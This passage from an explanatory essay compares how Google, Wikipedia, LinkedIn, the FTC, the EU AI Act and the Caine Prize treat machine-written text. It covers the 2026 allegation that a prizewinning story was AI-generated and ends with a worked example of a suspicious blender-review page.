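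Owners who switch may also be cutting costs in other ways, such as dismissing an editor, so the study should include similar sites that never switched. If serious errors rose from 20% to 30% of posts on the sites that switched, and from 20% to 24% on the others over the same years, only six of the ten percentage points could be due to switching. Some of those six might still come from dismissing an editor.

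The study should also count posts. If a fifth of a site's posts contain a serious error both before and after the switch, the machine is no worse than the freelancer. But if the site goes from publishing 100 posts to 230, its bad posts rise from 20 to 46 and its good ones from 80 to 184. Whether readers are better off depends on whether the extra good posts tell them anything new, so the judges would have to compare posts with one another as well as check each one.

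## What search engines, editors and regulators ask about a text

Researchers don't yet know whether machine-written pages are worse than the filler already on the web, but search engines, editors and regulators still have to decide how to treat them. Google mostly judges quality. Wikipedia's editors consider both quality and origin, and regulators care mainly about whether publishers deceive anyone. Organisers of literary prizes have to ask who wrote a story, as those of the Caine Prize for African Writing found in October 2026.

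### Google's rules

About two months after ChatGPT came out, Google (2023) announced that its ranking systems would reward good content regardless of how it was produced. It compared machine text to the articles people mass-produced in the content-farm era. Google had responded to those articles by changing its ranking, as it did with Panda, and nobody had expected it to ban all human writing.

Until March 2024, Google's spam rules singled out automation. Google then introduced a broader rule against "scaled content abuse", which its *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines as generating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The rule applies whether software, people or both produced the pages, so Google no longer has to show that a machine wrote them. Google made the change because the old rule was for cases where automation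 was obvious, and according to its *New ways we're tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search*, automation had become harder to recognise. One useful article by a model doesn't break the new rule, but thousands of useless articles written to order can, even if freelancers wrote them.

Google's spam policies still used this definition in November 2026. Their examples include using AI to generate many pages that add nothing for users, rewording or translating other sites' text, and spreading pages over several sites to hide how many there are. The policies now also cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in Google's search results.

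Origin still matters in Google's advice. In a guide to appearing in those AI answers, Google recommends first-hand reviews over summaries of what others have written, and advises against publishing anything that a model could easily produce. Its example of "commodity" content is "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers". A human freelancer could write that article too, but a first-hand review needs somebody who has used the product. Google's guidance on AI content also requires shops that list products through its Merchant Center to label AI-generated titles and descriptions.

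### What Google tells its raters

Google has about 16,000 people rate search results, according to TheGuideX's *Google Quality Rater Guidelines in 2026* (2026). They work from Google's 182-page handbook, *General Guidelines* (2025). The September 2025 version was still current in April 2026.

Google's quality raters must give a page the Lowest rating if almost all of its main content is copied, paraphrased or AI-generated, with little effort, originality or added value. Search Engine Roundtable's *Generative AI Mentions In Google's Search Quality Rater Guidelines* quotes the handbook's qualification that the use of AI doesn't determine the rating by itself. Milder cases get a Low rating, and PPC Land's *Google updates quality rater guidelines with AI content evaluation criteria* gives the example of "best" lists assembled from existing reviews.

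The handbook also tells raters to look for leftover phrases such as "As an AI language model". Such a phrase is good evidence that a machine wrote the text, and it suggests even more strongly that nobody read it before publishing it. A rater's mistake does the page little harm, because the ratings don't directly affect its position in search results. Google uses them to check how well its ranking systems work.

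There is less evidence on enforcement. Practical Ecommerce reported, seemingly when the 2024 rule was introduced, that Google had issued widespread manual penalties, which its staff impose on particular sites, for excessive AI-generated and low-grade content. Because the penalized sites had both faults, the report doesn't establish which one led to the penalties. Google said the resulting fall in low-quality, unoriginal content was 45% but didn't publish how it had measured this.

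Graphite later found that 14% of the articles ranking in Google were machine-written. Under a rule about quality, that is a failure of enforcement only if those articles were also bad, which Graphite didn't check.

### Wikipedia and LinkedIn

Since August 2025, administrators of the English-language Wikipedia have been able to delete a machine-written article without the usual week of discussion if it contains signs that nobody checked it. These signs include remarks addressed to the chatbot's user ("Here is your Wikipedia article"), references to works that don't exist, and citations unrelated to the subject. Administrators can't skip the discussion just because an article sounds like a chatbot wrote it.

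Some of these checks are mechanical. A fixed formula determines the last digit of a book's 13-digit ISBN from the other twelve. If a model makes up the digits at random, there is a 90% chance that the last one is wrong, so an editor can often expose an invented book without looking for it in a library. If an article cites three such books, the chance that all of them pass this check is one in 1,000.

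In March 2026 Wikipedia's editors went further and prohibited using language models to generate or rewrite articles, except for basic copyediting of an editor's own text and for translation. Even an accurate, well-sourced article by a model now breaks the rules. The reasons are still largely about quality, since model text often breaks Wikipedia's other rules, such as the one requiring sources that support each claim. The ban is also meant to save volunteers' time, because a model can write in a minute what takes an hour to check. Wikipedia therefore uses origin as a quick clue to quality when deciding what to allow, but requires firmer evidence before deleting an article without discussion.

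LinkedIn lets users report posts as AI slop, a label that combines who wrote a post with whether it is any good. Users may call a post slop because they find it empty, whoever wrote it, and readers in the LinkedIn experiment sometimes suspected AI in posts written without it. A report therefore suggests that a user didn't want to read the post, but it is poor evidence of the post's origin.

### Regulators and honesty

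Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule has banned businesses from writing, buying or selling customer reviews or testimonials that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. The FTC says this covers AI-generated fakes, but a copywriter who invents a happy customer also breaks the rule. Using a model to tidy up a true review doesn't. Businesses that knowingly break the rule can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

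The FTC has been less consistent about companies that make AI writing tools. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose writing assistant could generate detailed customer reviews from very little input, and barred the company from offering the feature. It set that order aside in December 2025, though posting fake reviews is still illegal.

The European Union's AI Act requires anyone who professionally uses AI to generate or manipulate text, and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest, to disclose that they used AI. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment passed that summer postponed other parts of the Act, but not this one. A large exception covers text that a person has reviewed or that has gone through editorial control, as long as a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it.

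As a result, readers who see no label can't conclude that a person wrote the text. If publishers comply, a label means that nobody has both checked the text and taken responsibility for it, which may be more useful to know. Suppose a site publishes 1,000 machine-written reports on local politics. Reading them all, at ten minutes each and $9 an hour, would cost $1,500, while labelling them would cost almost nothing. A publisher who cares only about cost will choose the label, so labels will tend to mark the least careful work.

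The exception is also easy to abuse. The Act doesn't set a minimum time for a review, and an editor who only skims the reports will miss most of what is wrong with them.

### The Caine Prize dispute

In October 2026 Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza, a 37-year-old Zimbabwean writer, won the £10,000 Caine Prize with "The Blue Fighter". In the story, a civil servant quits his job during hyperinflation and spends money his family doesn't have on exotic fish.

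Days later, on Sunday 11 October, The Atlantic published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara arguing that the story seemed to be AI-generated. Mutsaka (2026) reported in *Zimbabwe's Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* that Pangram had flagged all of it except an excerpt from another author's poem. Vara also thought the narrator had a chatbot's personality. Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize, had heard of the allegation only on the Friday, according to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026). She wished the magazine had investigated for longer and had evidence from people as well as from Pangram.

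Kundizeza denied it. "For the avoidance of doubt, I wrote The Blue Fighter," he posted on X. He said he had drawn on his own family's life, and that the story had gone through the normal editorial process. He answered the suggestion that the story was unlike his earlier work by saying that writers can change their style and improve a good deal in five years or more. He also told Mutsaka that AI was biased against African writers.

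The prize opened a review on the day the article appeared and announced on 11 November that the award stands. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the reviewers interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, the magazine that first published the story. An independent forensic investigator examined the metadata of his drafts, which records when each file was created and edited. The drafts were four Word documents representing up to 27 hours of work. The story developed between April and June 2025, alongside a lot of correspondence with the poet whose work inspired it. The review found no evidence that Kundizeza had used generative AI. The board added that detectors alone aren't a reliable basis for deciding who wrote something, and it considers the matter closed.

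Kundizeza told the Associated Press he was "relieved" (Mutsaka, 2026, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*). The Atlantic has not withdrawn its argument. In NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), the magazine defended raising the possibility that Pangram was right, on the grounds that the detector had rated all 25 previous winners as entirely human. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still hold on to the Pangram score.

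### Weighing the two kinds of evidence

The comparison with earlier winners is a sensible check, but 25 stories are too few to show that errors are rare. A detector that wrongly flagged 11% of such stories would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 25. Pangram's very low false-positive rate in larger tests is better evidence, though those tests used mostly web pages, reviews and other everyday prose, not prizewinning fiction.

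The review's evidence is more direct because it concerns how this particular story was produced. The 27 hours of editing time recorded in the file are the weakest part, since someone could spend that long reworking a chatbot's draft. Successive versions in which the plot and sentences develop are much harder to explain if a chatbot wrote the story, as are letters to a poet from the same months. Outsiders have to rely on the prize's account for most of this, because its announcement summarises the drafts without reproducing them, and the prize had a reputation to protect. But it also had an independent investigator and access to documents that The Atlantic's article didn't draw on.

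NPR points out that all the authors accused of using AI in this year's prize scandals were nonwhite, a pattern Wakatama calls racism. Jamir Nazir of Trinidad, who won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, denied using AI, and the prize's review found the allegations against him unfounded. The Haitian-Canadian writer Thélyson Orélien also denied using AI, but the organisers of France's Prix Goncourt dropped his novel from their longlist after investigating.

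Bias could enter in two ways. The detector might make more mistakes on some people's writing, as older detectors did with non-native English speakers, though NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no such mistakes. People might also check some writers more than others. If they check mostly Black writers, most of the accusations will fall on Black writers, even if the detector is equally accurate for everyone. Tests of the software can't reveal this second bias, because it depends on whose stories people choose to check.

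For 2027 the Caine Prize requires an AI declaration from publishers for every story and from every shortlisted writer, according to Entangled Text's *Caine Prize opens 2027 entries with an AI ban* (2026). AI-generated text is ineligible even if a person has rewritten it, and so are stories translated by AI, but writers may use spelling and grammar tools. The prize will need a writer's consent before running a detector on a story, though a journalist could still paste a published story into Pangram without it.

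### Why a prize has to know

The judges had already assessed the quality of "The Blue Fighter" when they chose it from the shortlist. If someone proved that a model had written it, the sentences would be just as good, but the prize would have gone to a person who hadn't done the work. The prize rewards an achievement as well as a text. A search engine, by contrast, recommends pages for people to use, and they can benefit from a page without admiring its author.

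A prize's organizers can also find out much more than Google can, because they have only one winner a year, who can produce drafts and sit for interviews. The Caine review took a month. At that rate, investigating the 290,000 posts on the group of content farms that includes the egg site would take about 24,000 years, but Google's rule doesn't require it.

The difference between the rules is clearest when the writer and the quality point in opposite directions:

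| Who decides | Poor text that a person wrote | Good text that a model wrote and nobody reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Counts as spam if it is one of many pages made to rank | Can rank |
| Wikipedia | Editors fix or delete it | Breaks the rules |
| FTC | Illegal if it invents a customer or an experience | Legal if any experience it reports is real |
| EU AI Act | No duty to disclose | Publisher must disclose it if it informs the public on a matter of public interest |
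| Caine Prize | Eligible, with poor prospects | Ineligible |

### A suspicious page about blenders

Suppose a page called "The 10 Best Blenders of 2026" appears in search results. Its author, Emily, writes that she used the BlendStar 500 for a month and the jug never leaked. The page has ten affiliate links, praise from a customer called Sarah M., and no photographs of Emily's kitchen. A detector labels the text machine-written.

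A single page can't be scaled content abuse, so Google would have to look at the rest of the site. A site with 3,000 similar lists that add nothing to what the manufacturers and other reviewers have published would qualify. Google's policy on "thin affiliation", which covers affiliate pages whose descriptions and reviews are copied from the merchant, may also apply. The flag is a reason to check the other pages, but it adds nothing once someone has checked them. Google's rules allow a site to test blenders and have a model write up the results, but not to publish manufacturers' descriptions that it paid freelancers to copy.

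Suppose Emily had sent her list to a magazine. The editor can ask for receipts, photographs and the notes from her month with the blender, which would be enough to support what she says about the jug. If the magazine also bans machine prose, the editor needs her drafts, as the Caine Prize did. The editor can use a flag to decide when to ask, but shouldn't treat it as proof, since Emily may have an innocent explanation. A mistake at this stage would lead to an awkward email rather than a headline about her in a national magazine.

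The FTC would want to know whether Sarah M. and Emily exist and own the blender. Its investigators can demand the publisher's records, and if nobody there ever bought or borrowed a BlendStar 500, they have a case. The fake-review rule covers Sarah's quotation. It fits Emily's own review less neatly, because the rule is about customers, but the general American ban on deceptive business practices also covers false claims of testing. The flag adds very little, because Emily could have used the blender and had a model write the review, or made up the review herself without ever touching the blender.

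A European regulator enforcing the AI Act would probably not act on a list of blenders, because it is hardly a matter of public interest. An article about blenders that catch fire might qualify, and the flag would matter more there because the duty to disclose depends on whether AI produced the text. The publisher could still answer the flag by showing who reviewed the article and who is responsible for it.

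The buyer can't demand anyone's records, but their questions are easier to answer. They can check the manual to see whether the motor base can go under the tap. Complaints from owners on several unrelated sites are decent evidence about leaks, and a buyer who chooses a shop that accepts returns can send the blender back if it has other problems. Even a weak detector's flag is reason enough for the buyer to close the page, because if the flag is wrong, they have missed only one of many lists of blenders.
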